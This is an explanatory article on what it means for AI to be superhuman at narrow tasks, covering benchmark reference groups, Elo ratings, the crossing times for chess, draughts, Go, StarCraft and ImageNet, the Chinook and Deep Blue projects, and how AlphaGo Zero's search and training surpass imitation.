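# How AI Comes to Exceed Human Performance at Specific Tasks, and How the Comparison Is Made

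## What does it mean for a machine to be superhuman at a task?

A machine is superhuman at a task when it does that task better than the best people do, under stated conditions. The task is usually bounded, such as playing a single board game, reading one kind of medical image or solving one type of mathematical problem. Researchers call such a task, or a small family of them, a narrow domain. Chess, Go and Stratego are familiar examples. People also use "superhuman" more loosely, for a system that beats the average person or a few professionals on one occasion, and mixing up the two uses causes a lot of confusion about what machines can do.

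*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared two attending physicians with o1, a language model (a program that learns from text and answers in text), using the records of 76 patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. OpenAI, which made o1, had already replaced it by the time the study came out. The doctors and the model each listed the likely diagnoses at three points in the patient's stay, and two other physicians graded the lists without knowing which came from the model. At triage, when the record contains the least information, o1 gave the exact or a very close diagnosis for 51 patients (67.1%), while the two doctors did so for 42 (55.3%) and 38 (50.0%). By the time of admission to a ward, o1's lead over the stronger doctor had narrowed to two patients.

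An earlier version of the work was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024). The journal version dropped the word "superhuman", which made the title better. Calling a result like this superhuman means little without specifying the task, the reference group (the people the machine is compared with), the conditions, and whether average or worst-case performance counts.

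The task here was to list diagnoses from a text record. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey objected to a press release about "emergency room decisions", because emergency care also includes examining patients, coordinating a team and taking responsibility for what happens to them. The reference group was two experienced doctors at one hospital, who had not been selected as the world's best diagnosticians. Under the test conditions, the doctors and the model both worked from text alone, whereas a doctor at the bedside also sees and hears the patient. The percentages don't account for time or cost.

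The model's lead was an average. In a separate experiment with teaching cases, Brodeur and colleagues counted how many "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous ones, appeared on each list, and the preview version of o1 did not do significantly better than the doctors. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, who also commented on the study, pointed out that it contains no analysis of where or for whom the model fails. If its errors fall mostly on the elderly, or on people with unusual symptoms, the model could serve those patients badly despite its good average.

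*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) criticizes definitions of general machine intelligence on much the same grounds. A phrase such as "better than the average human" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what access and effort each side is allowed. These choices can change whether a machine counts as superhuman, as they have for Atari video games.

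### Who the humans are

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) lists four things that "super-human performance" could mean: better than the average person, better than the average expert, better than any person, or better than humanity's entire collective ability. The distance between these can be enormous. Atari games are a standard benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule on which researchers compare systems. For years researchers reported results on the following scale:

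normalised score = (program's score − random player's score) / (human baseline − random player's score)

On the scale commonly used for Atari games, random play gets 0% and the human baseline, the measured score of a stated group of people, gets 100%. Rainbow, a leading program of its day, had a median of about 200% across the games. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) compared it with human world records, whose median was about 4,400% on the same scale. When the records replaced the old baseline, the same program's median fell to 4.2%, and it beat the record in 2 games out of 58. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) again objected to the old baseline after a later program had passed it on all 57 games of the usual set.

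In the same data, the time limit affects how the program compares with humans. In an easy game such as Atlantis, the program never dies, so its score grows in proportion to playing time, and a thirty-minute limit yields six times the score of a five-minute one. Human record holders had played for hours, so the limit was unfair to the program. When Toromanoff and colleagues removed the limit for their own retrained Rainbow, it beat three records instead of one, a small improvement.

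Tools raise a harder problem. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, observes that people become more capable as their technology improves, so the human threshold keeps moving. The report defines superintelligence as superhuman ability across virtually all tasks of human interest. If any tool were allowed, people could match a superintelligence by first building one and giving it the task. To keep the threshold fixed, the report compares AI with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, although nobody will ever run this comparison.

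### From infrahuman to optimal

Even when the task and the people used for comparison are fixed, a machine's ability can fall at several levels. Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI safety, ranks these levels and takes most of its examples from chess.

An infrahuman program is definitely weaker than its human opponents, though it may find a surprising move. Chess computers in 1986 were infrahuman compared with a master. A par-human program wins some games and loses others, as a home computer did in 1991 against a strong amateur. A superhuman program always wins, and Arbital dates that stage in chess to 2006. An efficient program meets a stricter standard: human advice no longer improves its results. For some years after chess programs overtook champions, a person and a program together could still beat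 a program alone. Arbital dates the end of that period to around 2016, with some doubt about the evidence. A program is optimal when no better play is possible. Checkers reached this stage in 2007, when researchers proved that perfect play from the opening position leads to a draw and had a program that could hold the draw.

The rungs do not always come in this order. People can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly in an afternoon, so optimal play there is not superhuman. A program can also beat every master yet occasionally play a move that a master can see is wrong, which makes it superhuman but not efficient. Amateurs have exploited such weaknesses to beat Go programs far stronger than any human champion.

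How far a machine can surpass people at a task depends on how far people are from the best possible performance. In arithmetic, a computer can be billions of times faster than a person. In Go, masters used to think they were one or two stones weaker than a perfect player, where a stone is a free move that the stronger player gives the weaker one at the start. After playing AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, some raised their estimate to three or four stones.

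Genewein and colleagues consider a definition of superintelligence close to Arbital's "efficient", under which the system alone does as well as the system together with a large group of people. They reject it because it sets the bar higher, perhaps much higher, and because it could mislead people into thinking humans are obsolete. People would still be needed to direct the system toward goals they find worthwhile.

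### Percentiles

A second way to grade machines is by where they would rank among people. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, also from Google DeepMind, define five levels of performance above "no AI". They wanted to measure progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine at least as capable as a person at most tasks, but they grade narrow systems on the same scale.

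| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow systems at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | The voice assistants Siri and Alexa |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | The grammar checker Grammarly; the image generator DALL-E 2 |
| 4. Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess); AlphaGo (Go) |
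| 5. Superhuman | Better than 100% of people | AlphaFold (protein structures); AlphaZero (chess, Go and shogi); Stockfish (chess) |

Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion in 1997, and AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, in 2016, but Morris and colleagues place both systems one step below the top level. They call their placements approximate and do not justify each one. A likely reason is that the top level requires outperforming everybody, and Deep Blue lost one of its six games and AlphaGo one of its five. Genewein and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the levels, call AlphaGo superhuman without qualification, so the word has no settled threshold even within one laboratory.

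From level 2 upward, the percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question, so a program that writes English is compared only with people fluent and literate in English. The choice of comparison group can change a program's level. OpenAI reported that GPT-4, its 2023 language model, scored in the 90th percentile on the American bar exam. *Superhuman?*, an essay in the business professor Ethan Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing, cites a reanalysis that put it in the 69th percentile of all candidates and the 48th of those who passed. If the skilled adults are the people who qualify as lawyers, GPT-4 fell just short of level 2.

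The same essay uses the term more loosely. It counts a system as superhuman if it is "better than most humans, or even most experts", and its cases include GPT-4 outperforming 85% of humans at helping people see a painful situation in a better light. On the percentile scale that is a Competent result, well short of Superhuman. Research papers have used the word just as loosely. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) contrasts chess, where the machine had to play Garry Kasparov, with tests of language understanding, where the "human" score often came from online workers, some of them paid $3.60 an hour. Such averages shift with pay, time pressure and recruitment, as *H-ARC* (2024) cautions about its own figures. "Better than most people" would be the accurate phrase for these results.

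Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, go the other way and take the whole population of the world as the reference group. They give each test question a level

L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's people who would answer it correctly and B is a base that they estimate for each kind of ability. With B = 10, a question that one person in ten can answer has level 1, and a question that one in a thousand can answer has level 3. Since no test has a worldwide sample, they have a language model extrapolate from the groups that did sit it. The best of these extrapolations came close on subgroups whose real results they knew, though the step to the whole world remains a guess of a kind that is hard to check. The formula also has a ceiling. A question that exactly one living person could answer would come out just below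 level 10, and for a question that nobody can answer p is zero and the logarithm does not exist. Any scale made of human success rates stops at the best human.

### Elo ratings

Games escape this ceiling because machines can play each other. The usual measure of strength is the Elo rating, named after Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physicist and chess master; the World Chess Federation adopted his system in 1970. Each player has a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts the result. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then

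expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as half and a loss as 0. Suppose A has an Elo rating of 2800 and B has 2400. A's expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10^((2400 − 2800)/400)) = 1/1.1, or about 0.91, so A should score about 91 points over a hundred games. Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, a lead of 200 gives 0.76, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The expected score never reaches exactly 1, however large the lead, so saying that a player "always wins" can only mean that its lead is large.

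After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a fixed step, 10 for top chess players. If player A has an expected score of 0.91, A gains 0.9 points for a win and loses 9.1 for a loss. An upset therefore changes the ratings far more than an expected win.

The highest rating any person has held in classical chess is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. A program that took 91% of the points from a player of that strength would be rated about 3280. A second program that did the same to the first would be rated about 3680, and no human would need to play in that second match. However, ratings are meaningful only within the pool of players whose games produced them, so a number from a list of programs is not directly comparable with Carlsen's. An expected score is also an average, so it does not show how often a player loses. Over 100 games, 91 wins and 9 losses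 earn the same 91 points as 82 wins and 18 draws.

### How the machines learn and choose

Most of the recent results rely on neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. A chess network takes the position as a list of numbers and might output a probability for each legal move or an estimate of who will win. To train it, a program compares the output with a target, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this millions of times. If the targets are moves from human games, the network learns to imitate human players.

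In reinforcement learning, the system learns from rewards instead of targets. It tries actions, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The Atari programs learned this way from the screen image and the score. In self-play, a form of reinforcement learning, the system plays against itself or an earlier version of itself, so its opponent improves as it does and nobody has to supply human games.

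Search happens later, when the program works through possible continuations (this move, that reply, the next move) before choosing a move. A typical chess position has around 35 legal moves, so looking two moves ahead for each side means considering about 1.5 million sequences. A program must either be very fast or have a good way of choosing which sequences to ignore. Deep Blue relied mainly on speed, while AlphaZero uses a neural network, trained by self-play, to pick the sequences worth examining.

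### Why narrow ability does not imply general ability

A network trained this way on chess takes in chess positions and puts out moves. It cannot take in an X-ray or a contract, and training adjusted its weights only to reduce its errors at chess, so getting better at chess brings it no closer to reading either one.

A high test score is much weaker evidence of wider ability in a machine than in a person. Someone who does well on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which one completes a grid of abstract symbols, tends to be good at handling unfamiliar problems in general. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* points out that programs have beaten most people on these puzzles since the 1990s, after their designers had done much of the work by encoding the puzzles by hand. A program could solve every such grid and do nothing else. The test indicates wider ability in humans because they share a similar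 cognitive make-up, and machines are outside that population. Likewise, GPT-4's passing the bar exam is much weaker evidence that it can practise law than the same result would be for a person.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. It says that a modern computer can play far better than he does without much difficulty, while humans struggle to do so because their brains evolved for other work. If this is right, a computer's victory over the champion may show as much about human limits at chess as about the machine.

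For these reasons Morris and colleagues grade breadth separately from performance, with one column for narrow systems and one for general ones, and Genewein and colleagues exclude both AlphaGo and AlphaFold from superintelligence. Two columns may be too few, however. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports an objection by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel that generality is a matter of degree, for which they propose five levels. Language models are hard to classify because they attempt almost any task but perform unevenly. In an example from One Useful Thing, GPT-4 could make a good diagnosis and then get the arithmetic of the prescription wrong. Genewein and colleagues expect the unevenness to last, and predict that the first system to match a median person on most cognitive tasks will already be superhuman at many of them.

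## How long did machines take to pass the best human players?

In chess, about 49 years passed between the first program that played like a human beginner and the first with a higher rating than any person. The estimate comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. In October 2020, its researchers Katja Grace and Rick Korzekwa published estimates of this interval, called the crossing time, for four games and for classifying photographs. The games took decades, while classifying photographs took three years.

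| Task | Machine at beginner level | Machine at or near the top human level | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 years |
| English draughts (checkers) | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 years, and more than 33 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 years |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018, high professional level only | about 20 years |
| ImageNet image classification | 2012, level of untrained people | 2015, level of a trained person | 3 years |

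### Where the dates come from

Chess has the best records, but even there the dates are approximate. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), Grace estimates that machines took about 49 years, from 1957 to 2006, to go from beginner level, set at an Elo rating of 800, to surpassing the highest human rating. The 1957 date comes from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source for it. Another unsourced chart shows a machine above 1000 around 1950, but Grace chose the later date to avoid exaggerating the interval. In 2006, the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, when the human record was Garry Kasparov's 2851. These ratings come from different pools of players, so the 2006 date is also approximate. Ending at Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997 would shorten the interval to 40 years, but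 Grace did not use that date because winning one match does not prove a higher rating.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) starts from a program that Arthur Samuel of IBM demonstrated on television in 1956. Nobody recorded precisely how well it played. Part of the evidence that it was at least as good as a beginner is that IBM's share price reportedly rose fifteen points after shareholders saw it, though AI Impacts acknowledges that this is weak evidence.

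Early Go programs did not enter human tournaments, so nobody rated them. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) instead relies on informed guesses from David Fotland, who wrote a successful Go program, and from a Go wiki. According to these, programs were better than human beginners by 1987. The paper counts programs as having passed the best humans in 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player.

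The StarCraft figure is the weakest of the four. StarCraft is a video game in which players build and command armies in real time. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) dates the start of the crossing to the game's release in 1998, because people who write StarCraft programs thought a program could have beaten a newcomer from the outset. The crossing ends in December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar won 5–0 against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, who had placed about 13th in that year's championship circuit. AlphaStar was playing the sequel, StarCraft II, so the two dates belong to different games.

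AlphaStar had not passed the best human players by 2019. That year it placed within the top 0.15% of about 90,000 players on the European servers, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, so more than a hundred people could have ranked above it. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) largely agrees with many observers that AlphaStar won the 2018 games because it could control its armies faster and more accurately than any human.

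ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into categories. In the usual test, a person or program gets five guesses at the category of each picture. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) uses two human standards. The untrained standard is the median error rate of five people, the researchers and a few friends, who took the test with no time limit. It was 19%, and the neural network AlexNet beat it in 2012 with 15.3%. The trained standard is the error rate of the better of two people who had learned many of the categories and practised on a few hundred pictures. It was 5.1%, and a network beat it three years later, in 2015, with 4.5%.

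These labels are loose. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that follows the AI Impacts template, treats the same 5.1% as average human performance and dates superhuman performance to 2017, when a program had halved it. Nobody competes at sorting photographs, so nobody knows how well a person could do after years of practice. The three years therefore cover a much smaller part of the possible range of human skill than the decades in chess do. The same project adds limit Texas hold 'em poker, which took 18 years to go from an above-average program in 1997 to an unbeatable one in 2015. Being unbeatable is a stricter standard than beating the best human, so the comparable time would be shorter.

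### Chinook

Draughts took 38 years, and for most of that time hardly anyone was trying to beat the world champion. In the early 1960s Samuel's program won a game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM described in its publicity as one of the nation's foremost players, although his tournament results did not support this. Retellings exaggerated the win until people believed computers had solved the game, and most researchers moved on to chess. Apart from a program at Duke University in the 1970s, little happened until 1989, when Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, began the Chinook project. His main colleagues in the matches that followed were Robert Lake, Paul Lu and Martin Bryant, who also wrote a commercial draughts program.

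In 1992, Chinook searched at least 19 plies (moves by one player) ahead. It scored the positions it reached with an evaluation function, a formula that adds up about two dozen weighted features of the board. The team tried to set the weights automatically but got better results by hand, although they hoped never to have to do it by hand again.

Near the end of a game, Chinook could look up whether a position was won, lost or drawn. The team built these endgame databases by working backward. With one piece on the board, the side that owns it has won. Every move from a two-piece position leads either to a one-piece position, whose result is already known, or to another two-piece position, and play that only repeats positions is a draw. After solving all the two-piece positions, the program could do the same for three pieces, then continue adding one piece at a time. By the 1992 match, the databases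 covered every position with up to seven pieces, about 40 billion positions. Whenever its search reached one of them, Chinook used the exact result instead of an estimate.

The world draughts champion, Marion Tinsley, had lost only a handful of games in four decades. The program Chinook came second to him in the 1990 US championship, which earned it the right to challenge for his title. The draughts federations did not want a computer playing for a human championship. Tinsley, who was bored with human opponents, resigned the title and agreed to play anyway, so the federations created a separate man-machine championship. Schaeffer writes in *Man Versus Machine* that a team spent three years building the version of Chinook that played the match. Tinsley beat it in London in August 1992 by four wins to two, with 33 draws. Three of Chinook's losses came from opening mistakes, and the fourth was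 a forfeit in a drawn position.

For the rematch, the team moved to a computer with 16 processors, twice as many as before and each five times as fast. They enlarged the databases to 148 billion positions. They also took over Bryant's library of opening moves and ran Chinook for several months to check it, which led to several hundred corrections. The match began in Boston in August 1994. After six draws, Tinsley withdrew because of ill health. Doctors diagnosed cancer within days, and he died the following April.

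Chinook thus became champion without winning a game against him. In 1994, the date given in the table, it was about as good as the best player, perhaps slightly better or worse. Stronger evidence came from its 152 other games against masters and grandmasters in 1994 and 1995, of which it lost only one. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues, 2007) dates its clear superiority over all human players to 1996.

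They still wanted to know whether it could be beaten at all. Draughts has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, far too many to examine one by one, so they worked from both ends of the game. The databases eventually covered all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer. A second program searched forward from the opening until it reached positions in the databases. To prove that one side can avoid losing, the search needs only one good move for that side in each position, but it must consider every legal reply by the opponent, so it could skip most positions. It examined roughly 10^14 positions, about one in every five million, and established that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw.

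The proof took 18 calendar years, with more than 200 processors running at the peak in 1992 and about 50 computers in the final year. Work stopped for about five of those years because the next step after the eight-piece databases, which had taken from 1989 to 1996, was too large for the computers of the day. When Schaeffer and colleagues restarted in 2001, they recomputed in one month what had taken seven years.

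### Deep Blue

Chess received steadier attention than draughts, and a large company eventually paid for the work. A computer first beat a grandmaster in 1977, in a blitz game with five minutes per player. It took another 11 years for a computer to beat one at normal tournament speed, which gives people time to avoid simple mistakes (Hsu, 1999, *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*).

The work that led to Deep Blue began in 1985 with Feng-hsiung Hsu, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University. He designed a chip that generated chess moves and built it into a machine, ChipTest, which searched about 500,000 positions a second. Its successor, Deep Thought, searched about 700,000 and reached grandmaster level in 1988. The Computer History Museum's *Challenging the World Champion* records that IBM hired Hsu and his colleagues Murray Campbell and Thomas Anantharaman in 1989, the year Kasparov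 beat Deep Thought. Joe Hoane soon replaced Anantharaman and worked on dividing the search among many processors.

Hsu, Campbell and Hoane were the core of the project, according to the Computer History Museum's *The core Deep Blue team*. The wider group included the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. IBM paid for the project largely for commercial reasons. The Computer History Museum's *IBM Deep Blue Team* mentions the company's image as a leader in computing and a hope that the research would be useful in business and science.

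Deep Blue first played Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996. It used a new chip that had taken three years to design, and it searched about 100 million positions a second. Deep Blue won the opening game, the first time a reigning world champion had lost to a computer under tournament conditions. The score was level after four games, but by then Kasparov had worked out the machine's weaknesses, and he won the last two easily.

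Hsu concluded that speed alone was not enough. Kasparov could learn during a match, while Deep Blue could do so only poorly, so he could repeatedly exploit any gap in its chess knowledge. The same thing had happened in 1984, when the chess master David Levy beat the program Cray Blitz 4–0 although the two were of similar strength. For the rematch, Hsu put more chess knowledge onto the chip and treated speed as secondary. He also made the weight of each feature adjustable from software so that the team could correct a weakness overnight, and they changed weights between games in 1997.

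The 1997 machine had 30 processors, each controlling 16 custom chips, or 480 in total. In a 12-ply search, one processor searched the first four plies, which produced about a thousand positions. All 30 processors then searched four plies deeper, which produced about a million, and the chips searched the last four. Captures, checks and other forcing moves could extend a line to about 40 plies. In practice, the whole system searched about 200 million positions a second. Kasparov resigned the sixth and last game on 11 May 1997 and lost the match 2½ to 3½.

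A team that worked on little else took nine years to get a chess machine from grandmaster level to beating Kasparov, the world champion, and by the end the machine was nearly three hundred times faster. On the Elo scale, that improvement covers only a small part of the distance between a beginner and Kasparov.

### Is the range of human ability narrow?

These histories bear on a wider dispute about how soon a machine that reaches ordinary human ability will surpass the best people. The best-known argument that the distance is short is in *My Childhood Role Model*, a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI. Its diagram of intelligence puts the village idiot and Einstein almost at the same point, with a mouse and a chimpanzee to their left and a great deal of room to their right. In everyday life, the idiot and Einstein seem to mark the two ends of the scale.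 Yudkowsky argues that they have the same brain parts in the same arrangement, and that their brains differ only slightly compared with how much either differs from a chimpanzee's. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who saw the diagram in 2006, objected that Einstein belonged "way off on the right".

*Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), a Slate Star Codex blog post by Scott Alexander, describes what this would mean for forecasts. If AI reached the level of a chimpanzee in 2030, it might reach an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day. Alexander found the argument convincing until he saw Grace's figures for chess and Go.

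Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, thinks it is a mistake to infer from the similarity of human brains that machines will pass quickly from the worst human performance to the best. She imagines a yard of rocket cars with nearly identical designs. Some reach hundreds of miles an hour, while others barely crawl because their fuel tanks are broken. Someone who builds a first car from scratch and matches the slowest of these is still far from matching the fastest, because the homemade car lacks the design that the broken car shares with the fast ones. Human brains may differ in the same way. If harmful mutations cause much of the variation in intelligence, people would differ widely however hard it was to design a better brain, so an engineer could infer very little from the similarity of their brains.

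Grace's argument removes a reason to expect machines to cross the human range quickly, but it gives no reason to expect a slow crossing. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* offers one from the record of games, where machines improved gradually across the human range. Chess ratings support this. Using the dates in the table, the best program gained about 43 points a year on average from 1957 to 2006. From 2006 to 2020, the top rating on the Swedish list rose from 2902 to 3558, or about 47 points a year. Programs took decades to cross the human range because it is some 2,000 points wide, and their average pace hardly changed after they passed the best players.

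The date when machines reached beginner level is imprecise, but moving it by five or ten years still leaves chess and draughts taking more than 25 years to go from there to passing the best humans. Gaps in research are a bigger problem. Chinook came second in the US championship about a year after the project began and held the world title after five years, so the 38 years in draughts reflect when somebody tried more than how much work it took. But chess took longer than draughts even though researchers kept working on it, and the last stretch alone took Hsu's team most of a decade.

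How long a machine takes to pass the best human players also depends on the computers available. A team that started building Chinook in 2001 would have computed in a month the databases that took the original team seven years. Past times are therefore a poor guide to how long a project would take with today's hardware and methods.

A further difficulty for both sides is that Yudkowsky's claim concerns differences between brains, whereas a chess beginner and a champion differ mostly in practice. Magnus Carlsen had much the same brain when he was a beginner. The width of the human range in chess reflects centuries of accumulated study as well as talent, and a machine had to match both. In ImageNet, where people hardly practise, machines crossed the human range in three years. This fits the idea that the crossing takes longer where people practise more, but one task with a handful of human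 participants cannot establish it, and the methods of 2012 were also very different from those of 1957. AI Impacts itself acknowledges that general intelligence may behave differently from these narrow skills because training matters less to it.

Alexander considers a related explanation, that human brains are badly suited to chess. He compares a beginner to a child whose powerful computer can only run the building game Minecraft, and who has to make a very slow calculator out of Minecraft blocks. If beginners play chess this indirectly, their level may be close to the worst possible, and the first complete chess program, in 1957, may already have played about as well as they do. Chess would then have almost no subhuman range to compare with the human range, which is the comparison Yudkowsky's diagram is meant to show. Alexander doubts that this explains everything, because driving uses abilities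 that people did evolve, yet in 2017 self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst drivers and the best.

He leans toward thinking the human range really is wide, perhaps because human intelligence is so far above that of other animals that even a mediocre human could be much less intelligent and still surpass them. If so, machines would probably cross the range slowly in other fields too. It would also mean that evolution increased intelligence enormously in a short time, which suggests that, past some point, more of the same ingredients may be enough to increase it much further.

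The choice of games biases the evidence toward cases where machines were slow to pass the best humans. In a comment on the Slate Star Codex essay, alexsloat pointed out that people compare themselves with computers only where both sides have a chance of winning. No one holds matches in compiling spreadsheets, for example. Machines passed people in arithmetic so early and by so much that there was no contest to record, and AI Impacts had not studied arithmetic enough to include it.

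Both sides also assume that abilities can be measured on a single scale, an assumption that *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* identifies behind much talk of an intelligence explosion. But even within chess, Deep Blue in 1996 was far better than Kasparov at calculation and worse at adapting to an opponent. A machine with such uneven abilities can stay within the human range of ratings for years while its builders fix the weaknesses that people have learned to exploit.

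## How can a program come to play better than anyone it learned from?

The teams behind Chinook and Deep Blue wrote much of their programs' knowledge by hand. A neural network can instead learn to imitate strong players by predicting their moves. This saves experts a lot of work, but it pulls a program toward the level of the people it copies. The programs that went far beyond that level learned from moves better than any person could supply, which they found by searching ahead from each position. They also learned from the result of every game.

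### The limit of imitation

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that a perfect imitator cannot outperform its best teacher. If a network learns equally from several players and reproduces their habits exactly, its probability of choosing a move in any position is the average of the players' probabilities. The expected quality of its play is therefore the average of theirs, which cannot be higher than the best player's. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this a performance ceiling and adds that real demonstrators make mistakes, which even a perfect imitator copies.

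A program that only imitates its teachers can outperform them if it chooses moves differently than they do. According to *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), people are often confused about how an imitator could surpass the expert it copies. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly a program favours the most likely move. At a temperature of 1, it plays each move as often as the teachers did. Near 0, it almost always plays their most common move, which amounts to a majority vote among them.

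If three players each find the best move in a position 60% of the time and otherwise each make a different mistake, a program that imitates them perfectly also finds the best move 60% of the time. At a temperature near 0, the program instead chooses the players' most common move, as if they had voted, so it finds the best move every time. But if the players share a misconception and all choose the same bad move 60% of the time, the program chooses that move every time and plays worse than any of them.

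Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess games from the website Lichess. They trained several networks, each on games by players below a certain rating, using only the text of the moves, without a board or the rules. At a temperature near 0, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is much like a 1500-rated player who blunders at random, but that the same relationship does not hold between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. The stronger players' games also contained less variety, so a vote among their moves has less to correct.

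Most of the improvement came from a few positions where voting removed a serious blunder. Voting adds no new ideas, and Zhang and colleagues state that their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. A rating of 1500 is also well below master level, so averaging out mistakes does not explain how programs came to beat champions.

### How search and learning improve each other

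AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, learned Go without human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a cycle that the program repeated throughout training. A neural network proposes moves, a search improves on them, and training adjusts the network to match the search and to predict the winner. The next search starts from a better network.

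The network takes a board position and produces a policy and a value. The policy assigns a probability p to each move. The value v estimates the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Earlier versions of AlphaGo used separate networks for the policy and the value.

Before each move in training, the program runs 1,600 simulations. A simulation follows a path of moves from the current position into its possible continuations. At each position on the path, the program takes the move with the highest

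Q + k × P × √T / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move. P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations that have already taken it, and T is the total of N over all the moves available in that position. The constant k sets how much the search explores.

Everything after Q is an exploration bonus. It is large for a move with a high probability and few visits, and shrinks as the visits accumulate, so Q eventually determines the choice. When the path reaches a position that is new to the search, the network evaluates it once. The program then adds one visit to each move on the path and updates its average. Researchers call this method Monte Carlo tree search because older versions evaluated a position by playing semi-random games from it to the end.

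Suppose a position has three candidate moves, k is 1, and the program has run 100 simulations. The numbers are invented.

| Move | Probability P | Visits N | Average value Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 70 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.30 | 25 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.10 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

The network strongly prefers A, and A also has the best average so far. But C has had only five visits, so its bonus is large and the next simulation goes there. If this simulation reaches a position with a value of 0.65, C's average rises from 0.05 to (5 × 0.05 + 0.65)/6 = 0.15, and the search soon returns to C. If later simulations keep finding good positions after C, its average might climb to 0.40 while the averages for A and B stay the same. After 1,600 simulations, A would have about 80 visits, B about 30 and C about 1,490.

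The program turns these counts into a new set of probabilities, π. At a temperature of 1, each move's probability is its share of the visits, so A gets 5%, B gets 2% and C gets 93%. AlphaGo Zero chose moves with these probabilities for the first 30 moves of each training game, which kept the games varied. After that, it played the most visited move.

The search changed the probability of C from 10% to 93% because it examined positions that the network had not evaluated when it made its proposal. Where a simulation reaches the end of the game, the rules give the exact result, so no estimate is needed. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) points out that averaging over many positions also helps, because the errors in a network's values tend to cancel. The search in traditional chess programs instead assumes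 the best move for each side at every step, so a single large error can determine its choice.

The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends, then records the winner as z, which is +1 if the player to move in a given position went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term measures how far the predicted value v was from the actual result z. The second adds up π times the natural logarithm of p over all moves, and it is smallest when the network's probabilities p match the search's probabilities π. In the third term, θ is the network's weights, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and c is a small constant. This term discourages large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games.

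In the example, suppose the network had given the position a value of 0.10 and the player to move won. The first term is (1 − 0.10)² = 0.81 and the second is 2.19, so the loss is 3.00 without the small third term. If training changes the value to 0.40 and the three probabilities to 0.30, 0.15 and 0.55, the two terms fall to 0.36 and 0.65, totalling 1.01. In the next similar position, the network gives C the highest probability. The search can then use its simulations on the replies to C from the start, and so look further ahead than before.

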